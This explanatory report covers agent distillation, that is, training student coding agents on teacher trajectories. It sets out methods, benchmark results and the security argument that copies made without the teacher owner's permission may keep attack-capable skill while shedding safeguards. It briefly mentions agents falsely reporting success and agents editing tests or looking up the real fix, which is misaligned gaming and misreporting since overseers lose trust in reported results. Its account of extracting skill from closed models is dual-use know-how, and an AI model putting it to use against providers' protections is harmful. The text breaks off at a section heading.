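# Distilling coding and tool-use agents, and the risk of attack-capable copies

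## What is agent distillation, and why is it a security question?

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *Adversarial Distillation* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) describes it as an efficient way to move skills from a large, expensive model into a smaller one with very little loss of performance. Developers routinely use it to make versions of their large models that answer faster, cost less per question or fit on a phone.

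The older form of the technique trained the student on information from inside the teacher, such as the probability the teacher assigned to every possible next word. With language models, a cruder form also works, in which a developer sends the teacher many questions, saves the answers, and trains the student on the pairs. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) similarly defined distillation as prompting one model for outputs that can be used to train another. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that a developer can target particular abilities through the choice and number of prompts.

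In agent distillation, the student trains on records of the teacher carrying out whole tasks rather than on single answers. The records include what the teacher looked at, which commands it ran and what it did when something went wrong.

### Agents, harnesses and trajectories

When a program starts failing its tests, a programmer can paste the error message into a chatbot and get back a suggested fix, or hand the whole job to an agent. An agent is a language model that works on a task over many turns by calling tools and reading what they return. A tool call is a short piece of structured text that requests an action outside the model, such as opening a file or running a command. The model only produces text, so software called the harness runs the tool calls and feeds the results back to the model.

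Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses*, cite earlier studies in which changing the harness but not the model substantially changed an agent's behaviour. A student agent's score therefore measures the student together with the harness used in the test.

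Luo and colleagues describe a version of the failing-test job in which a new release of a third-party library has removed a function the project relied on. The teacher agent runs the tests, traces the failure to the missing function, and swaps in the apparent replacement throughout the project. The target test now passes, but the full suite shows a new failure caused by the swap. The agent undoes the change, writes a small wrapper that supports the new library while keeping the project's old behaviour, and reruns the full suite, which passes.

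The full record of such an attempt, called a trajectory, consists of the reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final answer. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) represents each trajectory as a sequence of triplets, each containing written reasoning, an action and feedback from the environment. In the library example, one triplet would contain the thought that the replacement function should work everywhere, the edit that applied it everywhere, and the test report showing that it didn't work everywhere.

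A trajectory can end with the agent claiming success when the task has failed. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose last message says the flight is booked, when the database may contain no reservation. Coding is a convenient field for distillation partly because tests catch most of these false claims without a human judge. The usual rule is to accept a fix only if the failing tests now pass and nothing that worked before has broken.

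Many of the strongest models are closed, meaning that they run only on their providers' computers, and customers' programs send text to them and get text back through an API (application programming interface). The provider keeps a closed model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, whereas anyone can download, run and retrain an open-weight model. But a customer who runs a harness against a closed model still collects most of the trajectory through ordinary use, because the harness has to read each tool call to carry it out.

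Providers do hold back the intermediate reasoning, so users get only the final answer and perhaps a summary. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls this protected reasoning and describes it as the model's internal record for working through a task. OpenAI thinks holding it back matters for attack skills in particular, and its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, has a section on why protecting exact reasoning traces is important for cyber safety.

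### What the whole record teaches

A student that saw only the final patch from the library example could learn that this wrapper fixes this failure in this project, but the patch would be useless in a project with different files and a different missing function. Luo and colleagues argue that a way of working does carry over: reproduce the failure first, keep edits local, run the targeted test and then the full suite, and roll back if something else breaks. The patch shows almost none of this, while the record of the work includes the order of the steps, the choice of tool at each one, and the response to a bad result.

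In reasoning distillation, a student model learns from a teacher's written chains of thought. *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools* (2025) notes that this is effective but does not equip the student to act on an external environment, and proposes fine-tuning the student on the teacher's complete trajectories instead. *AgentDistill* (2025) reviews several methods of this kind and describes them as preserving tool use and the breakdown of a task into parts as well as the reasoning.

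Luo and colleagues point out that a developer who keeps only the clean successes throws away the diagnosis and recovery that failed attempts contain. A bad decision kept together with its correction shows how an agent notices a mistake and repairs it. In the library example, the over-broad swap is the mistake, and it is probably the most instructive moment in the record. A student will make mistakes of its own, and an early one can put it in a situation that none of the teacher's records cover.

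Luo and colleagues define an agent's competence as its expected performance over a range of tasks on a given budget. A trajectory is one attempt at one task, and gives only limited evidence of that competence. Much of it is also detail that will never matter again, such as file names, so a student needs many varied trajectories to distinguish the agent's working habits from the particulars.

Their definition of agent distillation is wider than the one that matters for security. They count any lasting transfer of task-solving knowledge from teacher to student, whether it is stored in the student model's parameters, in saved objects such as scripts and written instructions, or in the harness. They exclude help that ends with the task, so an agent that consults a stronger model on one bug and keeps nothing doesn't count. The industry's warnings concern the parameters, because a developer who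 has trained the skill into a model no longer needs the teacher.

### Authorised and adversarial distillation

The most widely usable terms come from a February 2026 brief by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. The Forum describes authorised distillation as taking place inside one company or with an open-source model under a permissive licence. For example, CNAS reports that Black Forest Labs distilled its premium image generator into smaller open-weight versions, and that OpenAI and others offer distillation tools to business customers. A developer distilling its own model also has richer training material, because it can use the teacher's probabilities and internal activations.

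Adversarial distillation is distillation without the permission of the teacher's owner. The Forum writes that it often involves covert or indirect access, in which the copier sees only outputs, and that it often breaches the developer's terms of use or licence. Neither feature is required. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) uses a narrower term, "distillation attacks", for covert campaigns on an industrial scale. A graduate student who trains a model on a few thousand API answers against the rules is distilling without permission, but not on an industrial scale. In either case, the result depends partly on how many outputs the copier can obtain and how much computing power it has for training.

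People disagree about how serious a wrong this is. Toner describes it as a breach of contract, since the three US companies that reported such copying found that it violated their terms of service because its purpose was to train competing models. LawAI, in a legal commentary, objects that discussions of distillation often assume it is a form of theft. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, from a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, calls distillation an industry-standard technique and its use through closed APIs a long-standing grey area. Lambert knows the practice first-hand, having helped build the research institute Ai2's Olmo models, which are distilled from a mix of open and closed models. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, even the US security agencies accepted distillation as legitimate in their joint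 advisory of September 2026, and objected instead to coordinated extraction and the misuse of accounts.

The line is hard to enforce as well as to define. The Forum acknowledges that every extraction method it lists also has benign uses. With coding agents, the two kinds of use overlap almost completely, because a request to fix a failing test looks the same whether the customer wants the fix or a record of the steps the agent took.

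Whether a copy is licensed also does not determine whether it is dangerous, since a licensed copy can have weak protections and an unlicensed one can be harmless. The companies that warn about adversarial distillation stand to lose customers to cheap copies. That does not make their security argument wrong, but it is a good reason to examine it separately from the commercial one.

### The argument in four links

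Safeguards are everything that limits the misuse of a model: the refusals that training instils, the classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and answers), the checks on accounts and the monitoring of use. The security worry about agent distillation is that a copy could have the teacher's skill without them. Spelled out, it has four links:

1. A student can acquire skill from a teacher's outputs.
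2. Skill at coding carries over into skill at attacking computer systems.
3. The teacher's safeguards stay behind.
4. The copy reaches people who lacked the ability before.

The conclusion needs all four, and each can fail on its own. The sections that follow test them in turn.

Copying from outputs clearly works to some degree, but it is uncertain how much of the teacher's ability the student acquires. Luo and colleagues cite findings that a strong teacher's reasoning can exceed what a student has the capacity to learn. A student could also imitate the look of competent work, with its tidy plans and confident test runs, while failing on problems that are at all difficult. Even a partial copy may be a concern, though, because a student that falls well short of its teacher can still give an attacker knowledge he lacks.

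Distilling an agent's coding skill might also transfer its ability to attack systems, because the two share techniques. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* says that defensive and offensive work often draw on the same knowledge. In a sample task from Anthropic's guide to evaluations, for example, the agent has to repair a login system that fails when the password field is empty, so it must first understand how the flaw lets a stranger in. Still, attacking a defended system may take knowledge and persistence that ordinary bug-fixing doesn't exercise. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that this open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI lags far behind on cyber exploits, although a White House adviser alleges that Moonshot distilled it from an Anthropic model. If the allegation is true, much of the attack skill did not transfer.

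The Forum writes that distilled models keep strong coding abilities but have learned "little, if any" of their sources' safety training. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published the same day as the Forum's brief, likewise calls copies unlikely to retain the protections. Neither offers a measurement, but part of the claim doesn't need one. Account checks, classifiers and monitoring run on the provider's side, so a student model cannot learn them from the text of a coding session. Distillation can copy trained refusals, because they are part of the model's behavior, but a record of someone repairing a test suite will seldom contain one. The new owner can also add its own safeguards. Anthropic allows for this in its October post, objecting that illicit distillation lets developers copy capabilities without creating safeguards to match.

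Finally, the risk depends on what happens to the copy after training. A company might keep it behind an API with its own checks or publish the parameters, and Anthropic argues that publication multiplies the risk because no government can then control the spread. The Decoder quotes the UK's AI Security Institute as seeing "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" in the growing cyber skills of open models. But a released copy adds little risk if an equally capable open-weight model was already available, or if the people who download it could already do the damage. Anthropic also fears that foreign laboratories will pass copied capabilities to their militaries and intelligence services. That worry is different because these services already have trained hackers, so a copied agent would mostly add speed and scale.

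## How is a completed task turned into training data for another model?

Copying an agent's skill starts with a large set of completed tasks. Luo and colleagues classify the methods that change a student's parameters by whether the teacher or the student made the decisions that led to the situations in the training data. In offline distillation, the teacher works through the tasks alone and the student later learns from the records. In on-policy distillation, the student attempts the tasks and the teacher corrects it on the states it reaches. Offline distillation is simpler and needs only the teacher's text output. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) describes it as the dominant way to train open agents for software repair.

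### From a bug report to a recorded attempt

Open-source projects supply many software repair tasks because they keep a public history of their problems. A user files an issue, which is a written report of a bug or a missing feature, and a developer later submits a patch, the set of code changes that resolves it. A training task consists of the issue, the project's files from just before the fix, a sandbox (an isolated environment where the agent can run commands), the tests that check the fix, and the developer's patch. The teacher gets the issue, the files and the sandbox. The tests and the patch are withheld from it and used to judge the result.

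Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA did this on a large scale in *OPEN-SWE-TRACES* (2026). They began with a public set of more than 32,000 tasks with working sandboxes and kept those in nine programming languages from projects whose licences allow reuse, which left about 20,000 developer fixes. Two open-weight teacher models then worked on these tasks in two public harnesses, OpenHands and SWE-agent. MiniMax-M2.5 wrote out its reasoning before acting, while Qwen3.5-122B did not. Attempts averaged between 58 and 131 turns, depending on the teacher and the harness, and the final collection holds 207,489 trajectories.

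Recording the attempts is easy because a harness already handles every tool call and result. The two harnesses save their logs in different formats, so Ahmad and colleagues converted them into one format that labels who produced each piece of text and separates the reasoning from the tool calls. The training program needs those labels to select which words the new model learns from.

The choice of harness affects the student too. Ahmad and colleagues tested their students on SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks built from real issues in open-source projects, where an agent's patch must pass the project's tests. Students trained on records from one harness had success rates 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points lower when they worked in the other. Evidently, students partly learn to use particular tools in a particular format.

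### Which attempts to keep

Some records are useless or misleading, so Ahmad and colleagues threw out attempts in which the sandbox crashed, the agent ran out of turns, the patch was empty, or the agent had changed the tests instead of the code. They also scanned every command for signs that the agent had searched the project's version history for the real fix, since a student model trained on such records might learn to look up answers.

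Many developers then apply outcome filtering. They sample several attempts at each task, apply each attempt's patch, and keep an attempt τ only if

T(patch(τ)) = 1

where T is the test suite, which returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. This is cheap, but it checks only the final state of the code. An agent that reasons well for forty turns and then mistypes one line contributes nothing. An agent that stumbles onto a passing patch contributes all of its stumbling, and the student learns to imitate that.

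*From Patches to Trajectories* measured the problem with two teachers on SWE-Gym, a set of training tasks from real Python projects. Depending on the teacher, 7.6% or 9.3% of the attempts that passed the filter had used up all 100 turns without finishing properly but happened to pass the tests. Between 65% and 70% of the tasks yielded no training data because the teacher never solved them, so the filtered data is missing the hard tasks.

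Sampling more attempts closes only a little of that gap. In *SWE-Trail*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model try 300 issues. A single attempt at each solved about 58 on average. A second attempt added 13 and a fifth added about 3, bringing the total after five attempts to 88. Failed attempts at the same issue mostly edited the same files, so the extra attempts were largely repetitive.

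More solved attempts don't necessarily make better training data. One version of Li and colleagues' collection system produced more of them than plain sampling, but the student trained on them improved by only 0.11 points on the multilingual version of SWE-bench. A second version used earlier attempts to decide where the teacher should try an alternative action, and its student improved by 2.33 points.

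Ahmad and colleagues found that students did better when their training data included failed attempts. Of the 207,489 attempts they collected, 65,244 solved the issue, which is 31%, although the paper gives a pass rate of about 40.6%. A student that reasoned in writing fixed 47.6% of the multilingual issues when trained on the full collection, against 40.5% when trained only on the successes. The full collection is about three times as large, so some of the gain may come from volume alone. Still, the result fits Luo and colleagues' view that failed attempts contain diagnosis and recovery worth learning.

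Another approach is to judge the steps as well as the ending, which *From Patches to Trajectories* does using the developer's patch. A language model works out from the patch which facts an agent would have to discover, and in what order, before the fix could make sense. The method then builds an attempt piece by piece, each time choosing the shortest continuation that uncovers enough of those facts. Students trained on only 1,800 of these attempts fixed up to 10.8 percentage points more of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of 500 Python issues, than students trained on attempts filtered by outcome.

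Using the patch can leak the answer into the record. An agent that already knows which line to change will go straight to it, and a student that copies this learns to jump to conclusions without evidence. The method therefore rejects steps that nothing earlier in the record justifies. Li and colleagues had a similar problem when they gave the teacher written advice from earlier attempts. The student trained on the results scored 2.8 points lower on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of issues, than one trained on plain samples, presumably because it had learned to rely on advice it no longer had.

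### What the student learns to predict

Once the collection is ready, the student trains on it through supervised fine-tuning. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a record, the student assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program then adjusts the student's parameters to make the actual next token more likely.

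Su, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *ACC*, write a trajectory in a form close to this:

τ = (q, (r₁, a₁, o₁), (r₂, a₂, o₂), …, y)

Here q is the task, r₁ is the reasoning in the first turn, a₁ is the action (the tool call), o₁ is the tool result, and y is the final answer. The last turn has some reasoning before y but no tool call. The student's training objective is to make this sum as small as possible:

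L = − Σ mᵢ · log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the i-th token in the record, and P is the probability the student gives it, given everything before it. The mask mᵢ is 1 for tokens in the reasoning, the actions and the final answer, and 0 for tokens in the task and the tool results. A token to which the student gave a probability of 90% adds about 0.1 to the sum, while one at 1% adds about 4.6. Training therefore changes the student most where it gave a low probability to what the teacher did.

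The mask leaves out tool results because the harness produces them, so the agent never has to write them. The student still reads them, because the right second action depends on the result of the first. The notation in *PACT* (Du, Luo and colleagues, 2026) likewise keeps tool results in the history that the student conditions on but leaves them out of the loss. Without the mask, most of the training effort would go into predicting the contents of files and test logs, and the student might learn to write an imaginary test report instead of running the tests.

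A small invented example gives a sense of the proportions. Suppose that an agent fixes a bug with four tool calls and a closing message, and that the token counts are as follows:

| Step | Reasoning | Action or answer | Tool output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the failing test | 50 | 25 | 900 |
| Open the faulty file | 40 | 20 | 2,100 |
| Edit the file | 90 | 85 | 60 |
| Run the full test suite | 40 | 25 | 1,140 |
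| Report the fix | 20 | 25 | 0 |
| Total | 240 | 180 | 4,200 |

Excluding the task description, the record has 4,620 tokens. The loss is computed only on the 240 reasoning tokens and the 180 action and answer tokens, which total 420, or 9% of the record. If the provider hides the reasoning, the student has 57% fewer tokens to learn from. This is one argument for withholding reasoning as a defence, but token counts are a crude measure of what a student can learn. The remaining 180 tokens still include every command the agent ran and every line it changed.

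Real records are far longer. Based on averages reported by Ahmad and colleagues, each attempt contains roughly 18,000 to 31,000 teacher-written tokens, so even one gives the student thousands of decisions to imitate.

Su and colleagues argue that the mask limits what the student learns. A tool result affects the student's parameters only through the tokens that come after it, and it has the most influence on the next action. The student therefore gets plenty of practice at choosing a sensible next command but little at combining evidence from many turns. To remedy this, they made a second kind of training data from a finished task by gathering its tool results into one long document, and trained a student to answer the original question directly from that document. The score of a 30-billion-parameter model rose from 50 to 68 on a test of keeping track of details across a long conversation.

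### Where fixed demonstrations run out

A student working alone can soon reach a situation that none of the teacher's records cover. In the library example from the previous section, suppose the student deletes a helper file that the teacher never touched. The next test run prints an error that appears nowhere in the training data. The student's next guess is then more likely to be wrong, and a wrong guess leads to situations even less like those in its training data.

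*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) connects this to an older result about imitation learning. If a student only copies an expert's demonstrations, its errors can grow with the square of the number of steps in the task. The errors grow only in proportion to the number of steps if the expert also labels the states that the student itself visits.

A simplified calculation shows where the square comes from. If a student makes a mistake on 1% of steps in familiar situations, and gets every step wrong after its first mistake, it will average about 0.5 wrong steps over a 10-step task and about 37 over a 100-step task. The task is ten times as long, but the student makes about seventy times as many errors. A student that recovered immediately from each mistake would average 0.1 wrong steps on the shorter task and 1 on the longer one.

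Real agents are less brittle than this. Error messages often contain good hints, and a collection that includes failed attempts has some examples of recovery. But those failures are the teacher's, and a weaker model makes different mistakes. In repair tasks that run to a hundred turns or more, even a mild version of the effect matters.

Fixed demonstrations also narrow the student's choices. Du and colleagues point out that several sequences of tool calls can often solve the same problem, but supervised fine-tuning pulls the student towards the recorded one. In their experiments with two small models, supervised fine-tuning alone lowered the average score on three sets of tool-use tests. The larger model's average fell from 25.9 to 22.7.

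### Correcting the student on its own attempts

On-policy distillation trains the student on the states that it reaches itself. *SWE-OPD* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a deliberately simple version to software repair. The student works on an issue in a real sandbox. The teacher then goes through the student's record and computes the probability that it would have written each of the student's tokens at that point. The loss excludes tool results, as in offline training.

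One of the two training objectives that He and colleagues tried compares the two models' probabilities for the token that the student actually chose:

A = log q − log p

where q is the teacher's probability and p is the student's. If A is positive, training makes the token more likely, and if A is negative, less likely. Suppose that the student starts to replace a function throughout the project and gave the first token of that edit a probability of 60%, while the teacher gives it 2%. Then A is about −3.4, a strong push away from the edit. The student gets a signal like this for every token it wrote, including those it wrote after going wrong. It doesn't have to solve the task to learn from it, and He and colleagues kept failed and unfinished attempts.

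He and colleagues also trained the same student on the teacher's attempts at the same 5,000 tasks. That student's scores fell by 1.4 to 3.1 points across the three versions of SWE-bench, while the on-policy students' scores rose by 2.0 to 3.8 points. The comparison favors the on-policy method because the teacher's attempts were not filtered by outcome either. The researchers expect that training on only the successful attempts would close part of the gap, and they do not claim to have beaten the best offline methods.

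The teacher can be a poor guide where the student most needs one. In *Collect for Coverage, Replay with Evidence*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) let a student begin some tasks and a teacher finish them. They found that the teacher was more often unsure what should come next around the points where it took over. A strong model rarely ends up in the situations that a weak model's mistakes lead to, so it has had less practice recovering from them. Luo and colleagues describe a method that gives the teacher's corrections less weight as the two models' predictions diverge.

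The other difficulty is the amount of computation. The student keeps changing during training, so in principle it keeps needing fresh attempts, each with a working sandbox and perhaps a hundred turns. Hou and colleagues reduce the computation by storing histories in advance. During training, the current student writes a single response at a point in a stored history and the teacher scores it, but nobody runs the resulting command. They also discard the responses on which the teacher is least certain. On SWE-bench Verified, their student improved from 53.2% before training to 59.5%, compared with 54.7% for supervised fine-tuning on teacher attempts and 57.7% for the better of their two on-policy versions with live attempts. The stored version took 45% less training time than on-policy training with live attempts.

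He and colleagues tried an even simpler method, collecting the untrained student's attempts once, having the teacher score them once, and reusing the scores. This cut computing time by 59% to 73%, and the students still improved on every benchmark. Both shortcuts fall between the two ends of Luo and colleagues' map because the stored states come partly or wholly from the student, but not from its current version.

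On-policy training can also fail in ways that a developer watching only the loss would miss. Under He and colleagues' other objective, which compares the two models on many candidate tokens at once, one student began repeating itself endlessly while its loss kept falling.

### Why an ordinary API is not enough

The on-policy method needs the teacher's probabilities for the student's text at every point in records that can exceed 128,000 tokens. The objective that compares many candidates needs the teacher's probability for each of the student's 128 most likely tokens at each point. Even an API that reports probabilities for its own model's output doesn't supply these probabilities.

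If the two models divide text into different tokens, the developer also has to match up the pieces. He and colleagues showed that a crude match can be enough. They used a teacher from the Chinese company DeepSeek and a student from a different model family, and averaged the probabilities over pieces that didn't line up. The student gained 2.6 to 4.6 points. They could do all of this because they ran the teachers on their own computers.

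Full on-policy distillation is therefore practical for a company copying its own model, or for anyone who has downloaded a strong open-weight one. Someone who can reach a closed model only through its API has to use written feedback instead. Luo and colleagues list corrections, critiques and preferences between attempts as forms of this feedback. A correction states what the student should have done, so it can serve as an example for supervised fine-tuning. A critique or preference must first be converted into a training target. Written feedback carries much less information than a probability for every token, but unlike fixed demonstrations, it can address the student's own mistakes.

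### The teacher as grader

In reinforcement learning, the student attempts tasks, and training makes the behaviour in its better-scoring attempts more likely. This requires a way to score attempts, but no demonstrated solutions. A common version runs several attempts at the same task and compares each score with the others. If every attempt fails, the scores are all equal and the student learns nothing from that task.

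In software repair, the project's tests can supply the score, but they usually give one verdict on a whole attempt. Du and colleagues call the result weak credit assignment, meaning the student gets little information about which of its decisions led to success or failure. Suppose a student works on the library problem for twelve turns, makes the over-broad swap in turn five, and fails the full test suite at the end. The careful diagnosis in the first four turns gets the same score of zero as the swap.

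*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* describes SCoRe, a method in which a stronger teacher model reviews the student's whole trajectory and locates the first error. The student then practises from that point, with rewards for the steps around it. In the library example, the student would start again just before the swap, with the good diagnosis already done.

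SCoRe waits until the attempt ends because many actions can be judged only later. Opening a file that looks unrelated may seem a waste of time until the bug turns out to be in it. A teacher that corrected each step as it happened would sometimes correct steps that were right. Hou and colleagues also have the teacher reread the record after the task is finished. The teacher picks out the turns whose diagnosis, correction or check was supported by later events, and the student trains only at those turns.

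Teachers also make mistakes when grading, and SCoRe includes a step to filter these out. Even so, grading suits a closed teacher better than on-policy scoring does, because the grade comes as ordinary text. The teacher doesn't have to solve the task, and the student can learn from its judgement without seeing a demonstration.

### The teacher as task writer

Reinforcement learning needs many tasks with reliable checks, and language models can help make them. A usable repair task needs a project that runs, a description of the problem, and tests that fail before the fix and pass after it. One way to make such a task is to start from working code and break it until a test fails, an approach that *From Patches to Trajectories* attributes to a project called SWE-smith. The original code then serves as a known solution, and a language model can describe the fault.

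Ahmad and colleagues describe other ways to produce training data. Scale-SWE used groups of cooperating agents to build a set of 100,000 tasks. SWE-World replaced the sandbox with a trained model that predicts what the tools would return, so the student can practise without running any code. Some of the teacher's knowledge then reaches the student through its practice environment.

It is debatable whether writing tasks for a student model counts as distillation. If a stronger model only sets the problems and the tests do all the scoring, the student finds its own solutions, while the teacher chooses what it practises and how hard the problems are. Luo and colleagues' definition requires some supervision that a developer can trace to the teacher, and they note that rewards from the environment alone don't show what the student learned from the teacher. A teacher that also grades the attempts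 would fit this definition better.

The quality of the tasks limits what the student can learn from them. *From Patches to Trajectories* cites independent audits which found that a considerable share of passing patches passed because of weak tests or hints in the issue text. Under outcome filtering, a weak test lets a bad example into the training data. In reinforcement learning, a weak test rewards the wrong patch each time the student finds it, so the student may become more likely to produce it.

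## How much of the teacher's coding ability does the student acquire?

To find out how much ability has passed to a student, researchers test it before and after training on issues that it has never seen, and test the teacher on the same issues. The share of the gap that training has closed is

s = (after − before) / (teacher − before)

If a student scores 30% before distillation and 50% after, and its teacher scores 70%, the student has closed half the gap. Few studies report all three scores. Ahmad and colleagues do, and their best student closed between a third and two thirds of the gap, depending on the benchmark.

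Most of the scores below are percentages of issues fixed on three versions of SWE-bench: Verified (500 Python issues), Multilingual (300 issues in other languages) and Pro (731 harder issues).

### A large gain from 200,000 attempts

Ahmad and colleagues made their best student by training Qwen3-Coder-30B, a programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on all 207,489 attempts. The student could then work with or without written reasoning, and it did better without. Qwen3.5-122B produced all the attempts without reasoning, so it is the natural teacher to compare the student with.

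| | Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 51.6 | 33.5 | 28.4 |
| Student after training | 61.7 | 57.1 | 36.8 |
| Teacher (Qwen3.5-122B) | 72.0 | 68.3 | 53.6 |
| Share of the gap closed | 50% | 68% | 33% |

The student closed the smallest share of the gap on Pro, which has the hardest issues. The 50% for Verified is the roughest figure, because Ahmad and colleagues took the teacher's score from its developer, with no harness named, and measured the other two scores themselves. On Verified, the student closed only 35% of the gap to the other teacher, MiniMax-M2.5, which has a published score of 80.2%.

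These scores also come from the harness in which the student did better. In the multilingual version of OpenHands, it fixed 48.4% of the Multilingual issues, compared with 57.1% in the better harness. Ahmad and colleagues found that in 5% to 10% of cases in the multilingual version, the student got stuck in loops and used up its turns.

The general-purpose version of the same model improved far more. Before training, it fixed 22.0% of the Verified issues in OpenHands, while the programming version fixed 51.6%. After both trained on the attempts without reasoning, the general-purpose version fixed 56.0% and the programming version 57.0% in the same harness. These attempts evidently supplied most of what the general-purpose model had lacked for this kind of work.

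Ahmad and colleagues also trained the programming model separately on each half of the collection. It scored 44.1% on Multilingual after training on MiniMax-M2.5's attempts, which include reasoning, and 51.3% after training on Qwen3.5-122B's, which don't. It also did better on Verified and Pro when trained on Qwen3.5-122B's attempts. The researchers suspect that a student needs more training before written reasoning helps it. Because the two halves also come from different teachers, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the reasoning. Still, it shows that a student can learn a lot from records that leave the reasoning out.

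### A smaller gain for a stronger starter

He et al. started with a smaller but newer student, Qwen3.5-9B, and taught it with Qwen3.6-27B, which is three times its size. They used 5,000 tasks, with one attempt at each. One version of the student learned to imitate the teacher's attempts, including the failed ones. Two others trained on-policy, one with the objective that compares the models on the chosen token and the other with the objective that compares them on 128 candidate tokens.

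| Qwen3.5-9B | Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.9 | 43.0 | 35.9 |
| After imitating the teacher | 54.8 | 40.5 | 34.5 |
| After on-policy training, chosen token | 61.7 | 45.2 | 37.9 |
| After on-policy training, 128 tokens | 60.5 | 45.8 | 39.4 |

Imitation lowered all three scores. The best on-policy gain on Verified, 3.8 points, is about 19 more issues solved out of 500. He and colleagues also list a reinforcement learning run without a teacher, which raised the same student by 1.3 points on Verified. They don't give the teacher's scores, so how much of the gap the student closed is unknown.

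Demonstrations helped a lot in one study and did harm in the other, most likely because the two models started at different levels. Before this training, Qwen3.5-9B fixed more of the Verified issues than Qwen3-Coder-30B did, so it had less to learn from an agent's demonstrations. He and colleagues suggest that imitating another model's attempts may distort the behavior of a model that its developer has already tuned. The amount of data also differed about fortyfold, and Ahmad and colleagues discarded attempts that ran out of turns, while He and colleagues kept them. Neither study tested which of these differences mattered most.

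On-policy training also worked on a much larger student, the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air. With GLM-5.2, a model from the same family, as its teacher, it gained 0.5 points on Verified, 3.4 on Multilingual and 1.3 on Pro. The gain on Verified is too small to mean much. He and colleagues averaged four runs per score, but scores can also vary between training runs on the same data. In one condition that Li and colleagues tested, three such runs ranged from 63% to 66%.

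GLM-4.5-Air learned more from the DeepSeek teacher than from GLM-5.2, which is in its own family. With attempts scored once in advance, it gained 2.6, 4.6 and 3.9 points from the DeepSeek teacher and 0.5, 3.0 and 1.7 from GLM-5.2. So a student doesn't need a closely related teacher, which matters if the worry is one company copying another's model.

The collapse mentioned in the previous section happened to GLM-4.5-Air under the 128-token objective, which had worked for Qwen3.5-9B. He and colleagues trace it to a flaw in how the loss treats tokens outside the 128. At each point, the loss is

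ℓ = Σ (p(v) / Z) · log( p(v) / q(v) )

where v runs over the 128 candidates, p and q are the student's and the teacher's probabilities, and Z is the total probability that the student gives to the candidates.

An invented example with two candidate tokens shows the problem. Suppose the student and the teacher both give one candidate 60% and the other 30%, with the remaining 10% spread over all other tokens. The loss is then zero. If the student lowers the two candidates to 50% and 25%, the loss falls to log(50/60), or about −0.18, which counts as an improvement even though the student has moved away from the teacher. The 15% taken from the two candidates has gone to tokens that the teacher never scored, and nothing in the loss discourages the student from writing them.

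He and colleagues speculate, but have not shown, that GLM-4.5-Air suffered because it more often chose tokens to which its teacher gave low probability. They suggest that training then pushed more probability away from those tokens, and some of it escaped. If they are right, this objective is riskier when the student's and teacher's predictions differ a lot, as those of a small model and a frontier model might.

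### Does the student copy the method or the result?

A student could score about as well as its teacher while working differently, or work the same way and still fail. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared how ten coding agents work, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its student SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open model trained on Claude's trajectories. The study analysed 284 attempts by the teacher and 498 by the student on SWE-bench Verified.

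Oderinwale reduced each agent's attempts to sequences of standard actions, such as searching the project, reading and editing files, and running tests. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how differently two agents distribute their work over these actions, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The teacher and its student differed by 0.25, less than any other pair of the ten agents. Different generations of models from the same family differed by about 0.52, and the same model in two harnesses by about 0.53.

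The student, SWE-agent-LM-32B, even picked up a pattern of behavior from its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The most distinctive pair of actions for both models was creating a file and then running a test, which was not the case for any of the other eight agents.

The student's actions were also less varied than the teacher's. Their entropy, a measure of unpredictability, was 0.41 bits lower, which is roughly equivalent to choosing among a quarter fewer equally likely options. This fits the narrowing effect of fixed demonstrations that Du and colleagues described. But the student's successful attempts shared only 20.4% of the teacher's tool signatures, which describe tool calls in more detail than the standard actions do. Its failed attempts shared 19.3%.

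The difference between those two figures is about one percentage point, which is weak support for Oderinwale's suggestion that mimicking the teacher may help the student succeed. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, and Oderinwale did not test the student's base model, so some of the resemblance could have existed before the training. The shared harness is a less serious problem, because several other Claude models also ran in it and were much less alike.

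Two training studies give stronger evidence that students pick up habits from their training records, because they changed the records and then measured how the students behaved. *From Patches to Trajectories* compared students trained on ordinary successful attempts with students trained on its specially built ones, which were 9.3% shorter and contained 31% less rereading of files. At test time, the students trained on the built attempts took 10.3% fewer steps and reread files 19.5% less. Li and colleagues also found that records with fewer actions and repeated reads produced students with fewer of both.

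Students also pick up the teacher's bad habits. When *From Patches to Trajectories* removed its check that rejects unjustified steps, a 32-billion-parameter student's score on Verified fell from 50.4% to 43.2%, and a 14-billion-parameter student's score fell by 8.2 points. So the student copies the teacher's method, including its flaws, but applies it with weaker judgement, which would explain how an agent can closely resemble its teacher and still fix far fewer issues.

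### What holds the student back

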